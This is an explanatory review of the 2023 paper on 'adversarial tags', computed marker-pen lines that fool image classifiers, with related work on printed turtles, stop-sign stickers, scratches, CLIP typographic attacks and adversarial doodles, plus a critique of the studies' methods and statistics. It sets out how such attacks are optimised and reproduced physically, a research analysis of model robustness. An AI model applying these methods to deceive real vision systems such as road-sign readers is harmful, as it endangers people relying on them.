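# Adversarial Tags: The 2023 Paper "Human-Producible Adversarial Examples"

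## Adversarial examples and the idea of drawing them by hand

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine learning model gets it wrong but a person would not. The input is typically a photograph. A program changes the pixel values slightly, and the model misidentifies an object it had identified correctly, though a person sees no difference. Most of these altered photographs exist only as files, and researchers who wanted a physical copy have usually had to print it.

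*Human-Producible Adversarial Examples* (Khachaturov, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes adversarial examples that people can draw with a marker pen. A program computes a few straight black lines for an image, and a person copies them by hand onto a print of it to try to change the model's answer. The six researchers, from Cambridge, Wisconsin–Madison, Oxford and Edinburgh, called such a set of lines an adversarial tag, after graffiti. They reported that four lines were enough to disrupt the model in 54.8% of cases.

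### What a classifier outputs, and what counts as fooling it

An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a probability for every class on a fixed list. Much of the work below uses the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and "rifle" and "espresso" are two of those classes. We write f(x)ᵢ for the probability that classifier f gives to class i when it receives image x. The classifier's label, C(x), is the class with the highest probability. If the true label is y, an adversarial example is an altered image x′ that stays close to x but for which C(x′) ≠ y.

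A flip is a change in the top label, and a very small change in scores can cause one. If "cup" falls from 0.40 to 0.38 while "bucket" rises from 0.38 to 0.40, the label flips, even though the classifier had low confidence in both labels before and after.

How close an altered image is to the original depends on the measure used. One common measure is the largest change to any single pixel, which suits alterations that nobody is supposed to see. Another, the L0 norm, is the number of pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changed. A pen line is a large change by the first measure but a small one by the second, because it turns some pixels completely black and leaves the rest alone.

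Attacks also differ in what the attacker wants and knows. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen label, which is normally harder. A white-box attacker has the model's internals and can therefore compute its gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to make a wrong label more likely. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the model's output. Adversarial tags come from a white-box method, and researchers disagree about how serious a threat such methods pose. *Adversarial Scratches* (Giulivi, Jere and colleagues, 2022) dismisses white-box attacks as no serious threat to commercial systems, because companies are unlikely to disclose their models. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) argues that an attacker could reverse-engineer a car's model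 closely enough, and that anyone building defences should assume a strong opponent anyway.

A classifier gives one label to a whole image, whereas a detector finds and labels the objects within it. An attack that fools a classifier may not fool a detector. Eykholt and colleagues attacked only classifiers. They acknowledged earlier experiments in which altered road signs had failed to fool the detectors of the time, but also mentioned follow-up work in which they extended their method to a detector called YOLO.

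### Getting past the camera

The standard white-box targeted attack searches for the image x′ that maximises log P(yₜ | x′), the log-probability of the target label yₜ, while keeping x′ within a small distance ε of the original. The resulting image is optimised for one exact grid of pixel values. If someone prints it and photographs the print from the side under a desk lamp, the classifier receives a different grid.

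In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) cite earlier work in which printed adversarial examples still fooled a classifier through a phone camera if the camera faced the page nearly straight on. Standard examples stopped working when the viewpoint, lighting and camera noise varied, and Athalye and colleagues noted that one could reasonably have concluded that real systems were safe.

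Their remedy was to put the camera's distortions inside the optimisation. They called the method Expectation Over Transformation. Instead of asking for an image that fools the classifier once, it asks for an image that fools the classifier on average over a chosen distribution T of random transformations t:

maximise over x′: E[ log P(yₜ | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ], with t drawn from T

The first term rewards the target label after the transformation. The second penalises visible difference, where d is a distance that roughly tracks human colour perception and λ is a weight. At each step the program samples a new batch of transformations, computes the gradient through them, and adjusts the image. For flat pictures the transformations were rotation, rescaling, shifts, brightness and noise. For solid objects the team treated rendering a textured 3D shape as the transformation, and added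 random colour errors because their 3D printer did not reproduce colours reliably.

The classifier chose the target label an average of 96.4% of the time across 1,000 altered ImageNet pictures, each tested under 1,000 random transformations. The team then printed a turtle with "rifle" as its randomly chosen target and photographed it 100 times from many angles. The classifier called it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16, and called it a turtle in two. It classified a baseball with the target "espresso" as espresso in 59 of 100 photographs. It labeled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

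Athalye and colleagues found that the wider the range of transformations an example has to survive, the larger, and so more visible, the alteration generally has to be. This was still a problem in 2024, when Xu, Szyller and colleagues wrote in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* that methods for physical attacks often drop the limit on the size of the change and leave obvious marks.

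Eykholt and colleagues accepted that their mark would be noticeable and disguised it. They worked with a stop sign and described the obstacles to turning a digital attack into a physical one. The distance, angle and light vary as a car approaches. Digital attacks usually alter the whole image, but an attacker can alter only the sign and not the trees behind it. Very faint changes may be too small for the camera to register, and printers reproduce colours inaccurately.

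Their algorithm deals with these in turn. It restricts the alteration to a mask on the surface of the sign. To place the mask, it first optimises a sparse alteration over the whole sign, finds the areas that matter most to the classifier, and then recomputes the alteration inside those areas. A penalty favours colours that a printer can produce. The optimisation uses both synthetic distortions and real photographs of signs, because the researchers suspected that synthetic distortions alone, such as those of Athalye and colleagues, would miss some physical effects. They shaped the mask like graffiti, reasoning that people see vandalised signs all the time and ignore them.

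The final product was a set of black and white stickers. The classifier misread the stop sign as the chosen wrong sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames taken from a moving car. These results are strong, but the team had built and trained the road-sign classifiers and had full access to them during the attack.

By 2017 there was an attack that looked like graffiti, but the attacker still had to print the computed pattern, cut it out and stick it on.

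### What the marker pen changes

Since the mark would be visible anyway, Khachaturov and colleagues chose one that people can draw. They call an adversarial example human-producible if an untrained person can make it by hand, without a printer or projector. Straight black lines suit this because two endpoints define each line, there is no colour to match, and most people can join two points fairly well. The main source of error is now an unsteady hand instead of an inaccurate printer. Using an approach similar to that of Athalye and colleagues, they compute lines that should still work after small random disturbances.

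The bigger advantage over stickers is probably that a person can draw the mark on the spot with something already in their pocket, rather than that it requires less equipment. Khachaturov and colleagues class 2D printers with 3D printers as "sophisticated equipment", which seems exaggerated given that many homes have a 2D printer. Eykholt and colleagues also described their own stickers as low-cost.

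The term "human-producible" covers drawing the lines but not finding them. To find them, the attacker needs the model's internals, a picture of the thing to attack and a graphics processor (GPU) to run the optimisation, and the resulting tag is for that one image. A person with a marker and no computer can copy a tag but can't invent one, so someone with the skill and equipment has to design it first.

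### Was it the first?

Khachaturov and colleagues call their method the "first ever" to generate human-producible adversarial examples for the real world with nothing more complicated than a marker pen. Two earlier works are relevant to this claim, and neither is in the paper's reference list.

The technique in *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks*, by Jere, Rossi and colleagues (2019), is closer to that of adversarial tags. They also fooled classifiers with a few lines, either straight segments or simple curves, which they called adversarial scratches. A straight scratch is defined by seven numbers: two coordinates for each end and three for the colour. Because the attack is black-box, the program has no gradient to follow and uses an evolutionary search instead. It starts with a population of random scratches, tries each on the classifier, and mixes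 and mutates them, keeping a new scratch when it works better than the old one.

The headline success rates, 98.77% on ImageNet and 97.20% on CIFAR-10 (a set of tiny pictures in ten classes), come from a setting in which the scratch could take pixel values outside the range of a real image. Such a scratch is in effect blacker than black or whiter than white, so no pen could draw it. When the scratches were limited to colours within that range, three straight lines fooled the ImageNet classifier in 42% of cases. In the experiment headed "Physical Attack", the researchers drew nothing by hand and instead submitted scratched image files to Microsoft's online captioning service, which described a passenger jet as people flying kites.

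Giulivi and colleagues, a team that overlaps heavily with the first, returned to the idea in 2022 and came closer to attacks drawn by hand. They wanted attacks that someone could deploy on a real object, and said a marker or spray can could "in principle" apply their scratches, whereas rival methods needed a printed sticker. They noted that complicated curves are harder to draw, and that several scratches are harder to place than one because their relative positions matter. They used at most five. With three scratches, limited to eight strong colours, they fooled an ImageNet classifier on 97.9% of images using curves and 96.3% using straight segments. But they again tested only on digital images, including pictures of traffic signs. The lines were one pixel wide, and they left changes of pose, light and background to future work.

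The marker-pen idea was therefore in print before September 2023, for computed lines very like those in a tag and in a black-box version that requires less of the attacker, but the lines had not been drawn by hand. Giulivi and colleagues noted that a person might struggle to place several lines accurately enough, but did not test this. Khachaturov and colleagues tested it with volunteers.

The other precedent is harder to reconcile with the claim, because people did use a pen. In March 2021, Goh, Olah and colleagues published *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a study of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match pictures with text. Inside CLIP they found units that respond to a concept whether it appears as a picture or as a written word. This suggested a crude attack, which they called typographic, in which someone writes the wrong name on an object. They put handwritten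 labels on several common objects, including an apple, and the labels often changed the model's classification. Goh and colleagues note that any adversary could use the attack, including a six-year-old, and OpenAI's summary of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, says it needs "no more technology than pen and paper".

The handwritten labels were a proof of concept. The success rates come from an automated version, in which a program stamped a word at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. "Trash" made the classifier label pictures as a waste container 95.4% of the time. "Shark" led to the label great white shark 62.2% of the time, and "meow" to Siamese cat 46.5% of the time.

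The "first ever" claim does not hold up as worded, because an untrained person can write "iPod" on a piece of paper with a pen, and the attack works on real objects in front of a real camera. This example also contradicts the paper's opening premise that visual adversarial examples had so far either stayed digital or required equipment such as a printer. The typographic attack is even more human-producible than a tag, since the attacker can think it up as well as write it, without a GPU or access to the model.

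One could defend the claim, with some justification, by stressing the word "method". Goh and colleagues exploited a quirk of one kind of model, while Khachaturov and colleagues built a procedure that computes a new attack for each image. Goh and colleagues themselves say that typographic attacks only work on models with these word-and-picture units, whereas a tag does not depend on reading. CLIP arguably responds to something the picture really contains when it labels a dog covered in the word "pizza" as "pizza", but a tag's lines mean nothing to a person, and a classifier fooled by them has not responded to anything really in the picture.

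A narrower but still decent claim to be first holds up. Khachaturov and colleagues appear to be the first to compute abstract lines meant to fool an image classifier while allowing for human drawing error, have untrained people copy the lines onto paper, and measure how the classifier responded to the results.

### Publication history

"Human-Producible Adversarial Examples" appeared as a preprint on 30 September 2023, listed as submitted to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Khachaturov presented it at the University of Cambridge's Security Seminar on 28 November 2023. The finding is also part of his doctoral thesis, *Technical and societal implications of machine learning security* (2025), which is dated 5 December 2025 in the repository and lists two of the paper's co-authors, Robert Mullins and Ross Anderson, as advisors.

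The computer science bibliography dblp lists "Human-Producible Adversarial Examples", by Khachaturov and colleagues, as a 2023 preprint. No ICLR decision or reviews are known. Khachaturov and colleagues promise in the abstract to release the source code publicly, but no release is known.

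## How a tag is computed

Someone drawing a tag with a marker needs to know where to start and stop each line, and a white-box attacker's pixel gradients are little help with that. Khachaturov and colleagues therefore describe each line by four numbers, the horizontal and vertical coordinates of its two ends, and their program adjusts only those. A tag of four lines has sixteen adjustable numbers, compared with about 150,000 for a colour picture 224 pixels square.

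### Getting a gradient for a line

Ordinary drawing software gives no useful gradient for the position of a line's endpoint. To put a line on a screen, the software has to decide which pixels to fill, a step called rasterising. Mihai and Hare (2021), in *Differentiable Drawing and Sketching*, explain the problem with a single point on a row of pixels. If the software rounds positions down, points at 3.2 and 3.3 both fill pixel 3. Moving the point between them doesn't change the picture, so the gradient is zero. At 4.0 the filled pixel switches from 3 to 4, and the gradient does not exist. An optimiser therefore can't use the gradient to choose which way to move the point.

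Their solution is to give every pixel some ink, depending on how far it is from the line:

I(n) = exp(−d² / σ²)

Here n is the pixel's position, d is its distance from the nearest point of the line, and σ sets the width of the line (σ is about 0.549 times the thickness). To find the nearest point on a line from s to e, the program computes

u = ((n − s) · (e − s)) / ((e − s) · (e − s))

which is the position along the line, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. If u is below 0 the nearest point is s, if it is above 1 the nearest point is e, and otherwise it is s + u(e − s).

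For a line 4 pixels thick, σ is about 2.2. A pixel on the centre of the line gets the full value of 1, one 2 pixels away gets 0.44, and one 5 pixels away gets less than 0.01. If the line moves a tenth of a pixel closer to the pixel that was 2 away, that pixel's value rises from 0.44 to 0.47, a small change but enough to give a gradient.

The rest is the chain rule. The classifier's gradient gives the effect of each pixel on the loss L, the quantity the program is trying to reduce, and the drawing formula gives the effect of each coordinate on each pixel. For the horizontal coordinate of the start, sₓ, the program multiplies the two and adds up over all pixels:

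∂L/∂sₓ = Σₙ (∂L/∂I(n)) · (∂I(n)/∂sₓ)

Mihai and Hare developed their drawing method for making pictures rather than attacks. In one demonstration, they reproduced a Seurat painting in straight lines by repeatedly adjusting the lines to look more like the original. Khachaturov and colleagues kept the drawing method but used a classifier's output, instead of a comparison with a painting, to guide the adjustments.

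When lines cross, their ink should not add up to more than black. Mihai and Hare usually combine lines with the formula 1 − (1 − I₁)(1 − I₂)…, so two lines that each give a pixel a value of 0.8 together give it 0.96. They acknowledge that their method uses a lot of memory for large images with many lines and produces slightly blurry results. Neither matters much for a tag, because it has few lines and a person will redraw it with a pen.

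The program then puts the lines onto the photograph. Khachaturov and colleagues write that it subtracts the line pixels from the image, but their pseudocode adds them. In the usual convention 0 is black and 1 is white, so subtracting a full-strength line from a grey pixel of 0.6 gives −0.4, which the program would cut off at 0, or black. Adding it gives 1.6, which becomes white. The tags are black, so the text is presumably right, or else the line values in the pseudocode are already negative. Only the unreleased source code could settle this. Anyone who implemented the pseudocode literally could end up with white lines.

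### Adding and discarding lines

In principle, every pixel in the picture contributes to the gradient of every line, but the contribution fades so quickly with distance that only nearby pixels matter. With the 4-pixel line above, a pixel 20 away gets about 10⁻³⁶ of full ink, which is effectively zero. The optimiser can slide or tilt a line a little, but the gradient carries no information about whether the same line would do far more damage on the other side of the picture.

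Khachaturov and colleagues get around this with random trials, using a procedure they call generate-and-prune. Every 100 steps, the program adds 10 random lines to the current set. It then scores every line, old and new, and keeps the highest-scoring ones, leaving one more line than before. For example, a set of four lines grows to 14 and is cut to five. The program optimises those five for another 100 steps, adds 10 more, and cuts the resulting 15 to six.

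The score is the mean absolute gradient of the line's four coordinates. A line with gradients of 0.3, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.1 scores 0.2, so it ranks above a line with gradients of 0.02, −0.01, 0.01 and 0, which scores 0.01. Without absolute values, the first line's gradients would cancel out to zero.

This score measures how much the loss would change if the line moved slightly, which can differ from how much the line contributes to the attack. A line that has settled into the best position in its neighbourhood has a gradient near zero, because a small move in any direction makes almost no difference, but it might still account for most of the attack's effect. A new random line that contributes nothing can score highly because it lies next to something the classifier is sensitive to. The ranking therefore favours lines with room to improve, and could discard a good line that has finished improving.

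A more direct test would be to remove each line in turn and measure how much worse the attack gets. With 14 lines, this would take 14 extra evaluations of the loss every 100 steps, which seems feasible. But the program will move the surviving lines over the next 100 steps, so it is reasonable to prefer lines whose movement has an effect.

A random start can also be bad as a whole, so the program resets if it makes no progress for 1,000 steps. It stops altogether at 10,000 steps.

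### The robust loss

A tag that works only when every endpoint is exactly right would be useless to a person with a pen. Khachaturov and colleagues adapt the idea of optimising over random transformations, but they apply the randomness to the lines alone. At each step the program makes n = 4 noisy copies of the tag, draws each on the image, and adds up the losses:

L = − Σₖ log f(x ⊕ ℓₖ)ₜ, for k = 1 to 4

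Here ℓₖ is the k-th noisy copy of the lines, x ⊕ ℓₖ is the image with that copy drawn on it, and f(…)ₜ is the classifier's probability for class t. Each term is the negative log-likelihood of class t, which is small when that probability is near 1 and very large when it is near 0.

Two settings control the noise. Jitter (j = 0.05) randomly shifts the endpoints' coordinates, and erasure (e = 0.25) deletes some of the line's pixels, as if the pen had skipped.

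In a targeted attack, t is the label the attacker wants and the program minimises L. The logarithm makes the program favour tags that work reliably. Suppose one tag gives the target probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.01 on its four noisy copies, while another gives 0.3 on all four. The first has the higher average, but its loss is 6.9 against 4.8 for the second, because the copy that failed adds 4.6 by itself. Favouring reliability is right if a person will get only one attempt at drawing the tag.

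For an untargeted attack, t is the label the attacker wants to get rid of, and the sign changes, so the program lowers the log-likelihood of t. The sign change also reverses the loss's bias toward reliable tags. Suppose the true label is "cup". A tag that leaves "cup" at 0.2 on all four copies gives a summed log-likelihood of −6.4. One that leaves it at 0.9 on three copies and lowers it to 0.0001 on the fourth gives −9.5. The second tag scores better although it has probably failed on three copies out of four. These are invented extremes, and lines that badly confuse the classifier under one disturbance will often confuse it under others. Still, for untargeted tags, the loss looks less robust than its name suggests. One fix would be to minimise −log(1 − f(…)ₜ), which gets large whenever the classifier remains confident in the true label.

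Unlike Athalye and colleagues, Khachaturov and colleagues use noise to model only the imprecision of drawing by hand. They do not model the camera or scanner, the lighting, or the colour of the ink on the paper.

### How closely the noise resembles human error

With j = 0.05, each coordinate moves by at most 2.5% of the side of the image. The target was a YOLOv8 classifier, and Ultralytics, which makes those models, lists an input of 224 pixels for all five sizes of the classifier. The limit is therefore 5.6 pixels. On a print 10 cm wide, an endpoint can move up to 2.5 mm horizontally and 2.5 mm vertically, or about 3.5 mm diagonally.

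A tolerance of 2.5 mm is generous if people draw as precisely as the artists studied in *Where Do People Draw Lines?*. Cole, Golovinskiy and colleagues found that 75% of the lines in those artists' drawings of the same object were within 1 mm of a line in another drawing. Khachaturov and colleagues also cite less reassuring results from drawing research by Cole, Carson and Tchalenko, including proportions that are off by 20–30%.

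However, Cole and colleagues were studying whether different artists choose to draw the same features of an object, such as its outline, not how well people copy. Their 29 participants were mostly art students and reported an average of six years' training. Each first sketched the object freehand on blank paper, then redrew the sketch by tracing over a faint picture of the object. The researchers analyzed only the tracings, and they dropped 38 of the 208 drawings as careless because less than 90% of the object's outline had a drawn line within 1 mm. This was sensible for their purposes, but it removed the kind of error that matters for a tag.

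The measure can also understate differences between drawings, because it uses the distance to the nearest ink in the other drawing. If two people draw the same straight line and one stops 2 cm early, every point on the shorter line still has ink right beside it. People can also follow an outline as they draw, whereas a tag's lines may cut across a picture where there is no visible edge to follow.

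Tchalenko's *Segmentation and accuracy in copying and drawing* (2009) is closer to the task. He recorded 16 people, from experts to novices, as they copied a line drawing of a standing nude. The experts copied it accurately, but all of the beginners made marked errors in overall scale, proportion and shape.

Errors of that kind can easily exceed the jitter. If someone copying a 4 cm line onto the 10 cm print makes it 20–30% too long, the excess is 8–12 mm. Jitter at both ends can lengthen a horizontal or vertical line by at most 5 mm, and a diagonal one by about 7 mm, so the program has never tested the tag with an excess that large.

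In Tchalenko's study, only the experts broke the original up into simple line sections and copied them one at a time, which Tchalenko thinks is what makes accurate copying possible. A tag is already divided into straight lines, so beginners don't have to break it up themselves, and their errors may well be smaller than with a human figure.

The program jitters each endpoint independently, whereas a person's mistakes tend to be correlated. This is probably a bigger problem than the size of the jitter, which could simply be increased. *The influence of stimulus format on drawing*, a brain-imaging study of people copying lines, separates the mismatch between a drawn line and the original into differences of shape, rotation and scale. Independent jitter does rotate and stretch individual lines. But someone who draws the whole tag too large will spread all the lines too far apart, and someone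 who starts too far to the left may put everything too far to the left.

Independent jitter almost never moves all of a tag's endpoints together. A nine-line tag has 18 endpoints, and if each is equally likely to move left or right, all 18 move left in about one of every 262,000 copies. A full run of 10,000 steps, with four copies per step, makes only 40,000 copies. For a four-line tag the chance rises to one in 256, but such copies are still a tiny fraction of those the program optimises for. The program could easily apply a random shift, rotation and rescaling to the whole tag before jittering the separate endpoints.

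This should matter less when people draw on a print, because they can see that a line should start at the rim of the cup and so probably won't shift the whole tag. On a plain background, they have fewer visual cues.

The noise also doesn't simulate bent lines or forgotten ones. Shifting a line's two endpoints still produces a straight line, and erasure removes only part of a line's pixels. Khachaturov and colleagues tested with volunteers whether the robust loss helped people in practice.

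### Few long lines or many short ones

Khachaturov and colleagues compared tags of 8–12 long lines, each 80–120 pixels, with tags of 25–35 short lines, each 20–50 pixels, which use the same amount of ink. The two kinds were similarly successful, but the long lines needed nearly 25% fewer optimisation steps. Khachaturov and colleagues chose the long lines, which are also easier to copy.

The comparison is reasonably fair because both kinds of tag cover about the same amount of the picture. Ten lines of 100 pixels total 1,000 pixels, and 30 lines of 35 pixels total 1,050. However, the long-line tag has only 40 coordinates to optimise, against 120 for the short-line tag, which may be part of why it takes fewer steps.

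The person drawing the tag has to place 20 endpoints instead of 60, which leaves fewer chances for error. A slip of a given size also turns a long line less than a short one. If the two ends of a 100-pixel line each move 5.6 pixels sideways in opposite directions, the line turns by about 6 degrees. The same slip turns a 35-pixel line by about 18 degrees.

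## Whether people can reproduce a tag

### How often tags work on screen

*Human-Producible Adversarial Examples* first tests computed lines on digital pictures, since a tag that fails on screen is not worth copying. The test used 500 pictures from ImageNet's validation set and targeted YOLOv8n-cls, the smallest of the five YOLOv8 classifiers. One line changed the label in 15.2% of cases, four lines in 54.8%, nine in 81.8% and twelve in 87.8%.

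Each extra line changes fewer labels than the one before. From one line to four, each added line changes the label of about another 13% of the pictures. From nine to twelve, each adds only 2%, and at twelve lines 61 of the 500 pictures keep their label. With 500 pictures, the sampling error is small (about four percentage points either way on the four-line figure), so these are the most reliable numbers in the paper.

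It is less clear how much a flip matters. Many of ImageNet's thousand classes look alike, including over a hundred breeds of dog, and a change from "tree frog" to "chameleon" counts as a flip as much as a change from "tree frog" to "espresso". Some of the 54.8% will be confusions between similar classes, which a person might make too. *Adversarial Doodles* (Nara and Matsui, 2023), a similar project from the University of Tokyo, avoided ImageNet for this reason in the largest test of its own method. It used Caltech-101, an older collection with about a hundred broader categories.

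Targeted attacks mostly failed. Black lines can hide parts of an object and add edges, which is often enough to stop the classifier from labelling the image "tree frog", but they can't add the colours and textures that would make it label the image "espresso".

That can't be the whole explanation, because black strokes have done better elsewhere. In the 2023 version of their work, Nara and Matsui drew six black curves on each picture and got the chosen label in 66 of 100 cases for the ResNet-50 classifier and 76 of 100 for CLIP. Each curve had four control points, so a drawing had 48 adjustable numbers, as many as a tag of twelve straight lines. The curves also had a higher untargeted success rate than a twelve-line tag, at 100% for ResNet-50 and 99.5% for CLIP on 200 ImageNet pictures each. Nara and Matsui ran the optimisation from five different starting positions and kept the best result,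 which probably helped. They also used different classifiers, and curves can follow an outline more closely than straight lines can. But a more thorough search would probably have improved the targeted tags.

### The drawing study

To test whether people can reproduce a tag by hand, Khachaturov and colleagues prepared 320 collages of printed images. Four participants drew the lines onto the prints, using the digital version of each tag as a guide. The researchers then scanned the marked prints and ran the classifier on the scans.

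Printing and scanning alter a picture enough that only 65.9% of the clean prints kept their original label. To measure the scan-to-scan change, the researchers compared a scan of the clean print with a scan of the print with lines on it, and counted a success when the labels differed. Comparing each scanned drawing with the original file would have made many of the scanner's errors look like successes. The researchers also measured class retention, a much stricter test, in which the scanned drawing must get the same wrong label as the digital tag.

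The robust loss is the version of the optimisation that allows for unsteady hands. For untargeted tags, the scan-to-scan change was higher with it (77.8%) than without it (46.2%), as was class retention (25.9% compared with 7.7%).

These percentages are based on few drawings. The counts in the table below are inferred from the published percentages. A rate of 46.2% could mean 18 of 39 drawings or 6 of 13. The breakdown by number of lines rules out 6 of 13, because it includes a rate of 34.8%, which requires at least 23 drawings. The breakdown fits 8 of 23 plus 10 of 16, which makes 18 of 39. The same reasoning gives 21 of 27 for the robust tags.

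| Tags | Lines | Label changed between scans | Same wrong label as on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without robust loss | 3–7 | 62.5% (10 of 16) | 0% (0 of 16) |
| Without robust loss | 8 or more | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 13.0% (3 of 23) |
| Without robust loss | All | 46.2% (18 of 39) | 7.7% (3 of 39) |
| With robust loss | 3–7 | 100% (8 of 8) | 50.0% (4 of 8) |
| With robust loss | 8 or more | 68.4% (13 of 19) | 15.8% (3 of 19) |
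| With robust loss | All | 77.8% (21 of 27) | 25.9% (7 of 27) |

The 100% rate for robust tags of three to seven lines comes from only eight drawings. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 100%, so the true rate could be two in three.

There is only weak evidence that the robust loss helped. The same four people drew in both conditions and the same images recur, so a few fragile images or one careful participant could account for a good part of the 32-point gap between 18 of 39 and 21 of 27. If every drawing were an independent trial, the gap would have a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 54 points and a z-score of about 2.6, and a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in a hundred. The evidence from class retention is weaker still, with seven cases against three and a p-value of about 0.08 on an exact test.

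The number of excluded drawings is also a concern. Each condition began with 80 collages. Scanner losses alone would have left about 53 in each, but the inferred totals are 39 without the robust loss and 27 with it, so other exclusions must have removed roughly 14 and 26 collages. If those exclusions were related to how well the tag worked, the remaining robust tags are a favourable selection. Out of the original 80, the drawings changed the label in nearly the same number of cases, 18 without the robust loss and 21 with it. This comparison is too harsh, since an image that loses its label in the scanner can't be used to test the tag, but it shows how much the 77.8% depends on which drawings are excluded.

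### Would any lines have done?

Participants copied computed tags, but nobody drew the same number of lines in random places as a control. It is therefore hard to say how much of the 77.8% comes from the computation and how much from simply drawing lines on a picture with a marker.

A second clean print of each image would also have been useful. Printing and scanning alone changed about a third of the labels, and some images that kept their label in one scan would have lost it in another. Some of the changes attributed to the lines may therefore be scanner noise.

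Black-box attacks give a rough idea of how often random lines might fool a classifier. Giulivi and colleagues found that their search needed a median of 27 tries to fool an ImageNet classifier with three curved scratches, and six tries on traffic signs. Such a short search has little time to optimise the scratches. If each try were an independent guess, these medians would mean a success rate of about 2.5% per guess on a typical ImageNet image and about 11% on a typical traffic sign, so a single random set of thin scratches would usually fail. A tag covers more of the image. Three scratches add up to at most 399 pixels of line, one pixel wide, whereas a tag of ten long lines has about 1,000, and a marker makes a broader stroke. Random marker lines might well change the labels of a substantial share of images, though probably not as many as three in four.

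The tags computed without the robust loss serve as a partial control. They put a similar number of marker lines on the same sort of pictures but did worse. If the marker lines alone explained the results, the two kinds of tag should have done about equally well. However, this inference is limited by the comparison's small numbers and uneven exclusions.

Class retention, where a hand-drawn copy produces the same wrong label as the digital tag, is better evidence that the computed positions matter. With hundreds of wrong labels available, a copy is unlikely to match by accident, although the chance is higher than one in 999 because a classifier tends to confuse a given picture with the same few classes. Seven of the 21 successful robust drawings matched. The other 14 produced a different wrong label from the digital tag's. That is enough for an attacker who only wants a wrong label, but it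 means that people mostly reproduced the disruption without the particular error.

### Why did more lines do worse?

Tags with more lines work better on screen, and Jere and colleagues likewise found that adding scratches raised their success rate. In the drawing study, however, tags of eight or more lines did worse than tags of three to seven in both conditions. Neither gap would pass a conventional significance test alone, but together they give a z-score of about 2.4, so the pattern is probably real, subject to the same doubts about independence.

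Khachaturov and colleagues attribute this to copying error, because every extra line is another chance to draw something in the wrong place. This is plausible, particularly if the lines of a tag work in combination.

But the images in the two groups may differ. The program builds a tag by adding lines, and four lines were enough to change the classification of just over half of the 500 test pictures. If the program stopped once a tag worked, then the images with eight or more lines were mostly those for which fewer lines had failed. A tag that only just works on such an image has little margin, so a small drawing error would undo it. In that case, the extra lines are a sign of a difficult image, and asking people to draw fewer of them would not help.

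An attacker should prefer short tags if copying error is to blame, but should choose an easy image and add extra lines for margin if difficult images are to blame. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could compute a five-line and a ten-line tag for every image and have people copy both.

### The paper cup

The other physical test used a real object instead of a printed image. The classifier labelled a scene containing a paper cup "beer glass" with probability 0.87. Khachaturov and colleagues computed tags for the scene, and four participants reproduced the lines with tape, placing them beside the cup rather than on it. The label changed in every replication, whether or not the tags were computed with the robust loss.

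This is encouraging for the attack. With a label at 0.87, all the other classes together had at most 0.13, so the tape must have shifted the scores a long way. But every attempt succeeded under both losses, so the test gives no evidence that the robust loss helps people. Four successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate as low as 40%, and all the attempts used the same cup. The tag computed without the robust loss produced the label "nail" on screen, but none of its four tape versions kept that label.

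Tape is straight and has a constant width, so it removes the wobbles and bends that a person makes with a pen, and a participant can peel it off and try again. The test therefore provides little evidence about how well people can draw tags with a marker pen. The classifier's original label for the paper cup, "beer glass", was already wrong, so the tape replaced one mistake with another. This test had no control either. Placing a few strips of tape in arbitrary positions would have taken minutes and shown whether the classifier had reacted to this tag or to tape in general.

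### An independent test with curves

Nara and Matsui posted the first version of *Adversarial Doodles* in November 2023, about two months after the tags paper. They seem not to have known about that paper, since they describe their study as the first to attack an image classifier with human-drawn strokes. Their method is similar to the tags method, except that the lines are Bézier curves, which are smooth curves defined by a few control points.

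The program also allows for human error differently, and probably better, by randomly shifting and distorting the whole drawing instead of jittering each endpoint separately.

Their first test with people used CLIP, ten pictures of animals and ten possible labels. The program tried to draw doodles that would make CLIP label each animal as each of the other nine, and succeeded in 78 of 90 cases. Four students then used a tablet to copy those 78 doodles onto the digital pictures, without knowing the target labels. The copies produced the target label in 44 cases, or 56%. Straight-line tags mostly failed at this kind of targeted attack even on screen, although the attack is much easier with ten possible labels than with a thousand.

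Some of the doodles were also crude writing. Words in a picture tend to sway CLIP's classification, and the optimiser, without being set up to write, produced strokes that resembled the name of the target animal. Other doodles looked like sketches, such as spider's legs on a cat. People can copy both kinds more easily than abstract lines because they can see what the drawing is meant to be, so the 56% may make the method look better than it is in comparison with tags.

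Nara and Matsui then repeated the exercise with and without the random distortions. Without them, 81 of 90 doodles worked on the computer, but only 23 worked when students copied them by hand. With them, 76 worked on the computer and 50 by hand. The students did not know which condition each doodle came from, and their copies were about equally inaccurate in both, so the improvement came from the shape of the doodles rather than more careful drawing. This is considerably better evidence for the idea behind the robust loss than the tags study provides, because the effect is larger, the test was blind, and all 90 cases are counted. However, the experiment used a different kind of random disturbance and involved only four people and ten pictures.

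A September 2024 revision includes a larger study, with 20 participants aged 32 to 68. They used their own computers and tablets, and 11 drew in Microsoft Paint. The targets were ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, a classifier that cuts the picture into square patches and processes them together. The study had 400 cases for each combination of classifier and number of curves.

| Classifier | Curves | Successes on the computer | Successes copied by hand |
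|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 64 (16.0%) | 52 (13.0%) |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 247 (61.8%) | 208 (52.0%) |
| ViT-B/32 | 1 | 53 (13.3%) | 35 (8.8%) |
| ViT-B/32 | 3 | 171 (42.8%) | 131 (32.8%) |

Copying by hand reduced the number of successes surprisingly little. With three curves, people had 84% as many successes as the computer against ResNet-50 and 77% as many against ViT-B/32. These people drew directly on the digital picture, so the black was exactly black, the software set the stroke width, and no printer or scanner altered the rest of the image. Ordinary adults can evidently copy a few computed strokes well enough to fool a classifier. Much of the difficulty in the tags study may have come from working on paper.

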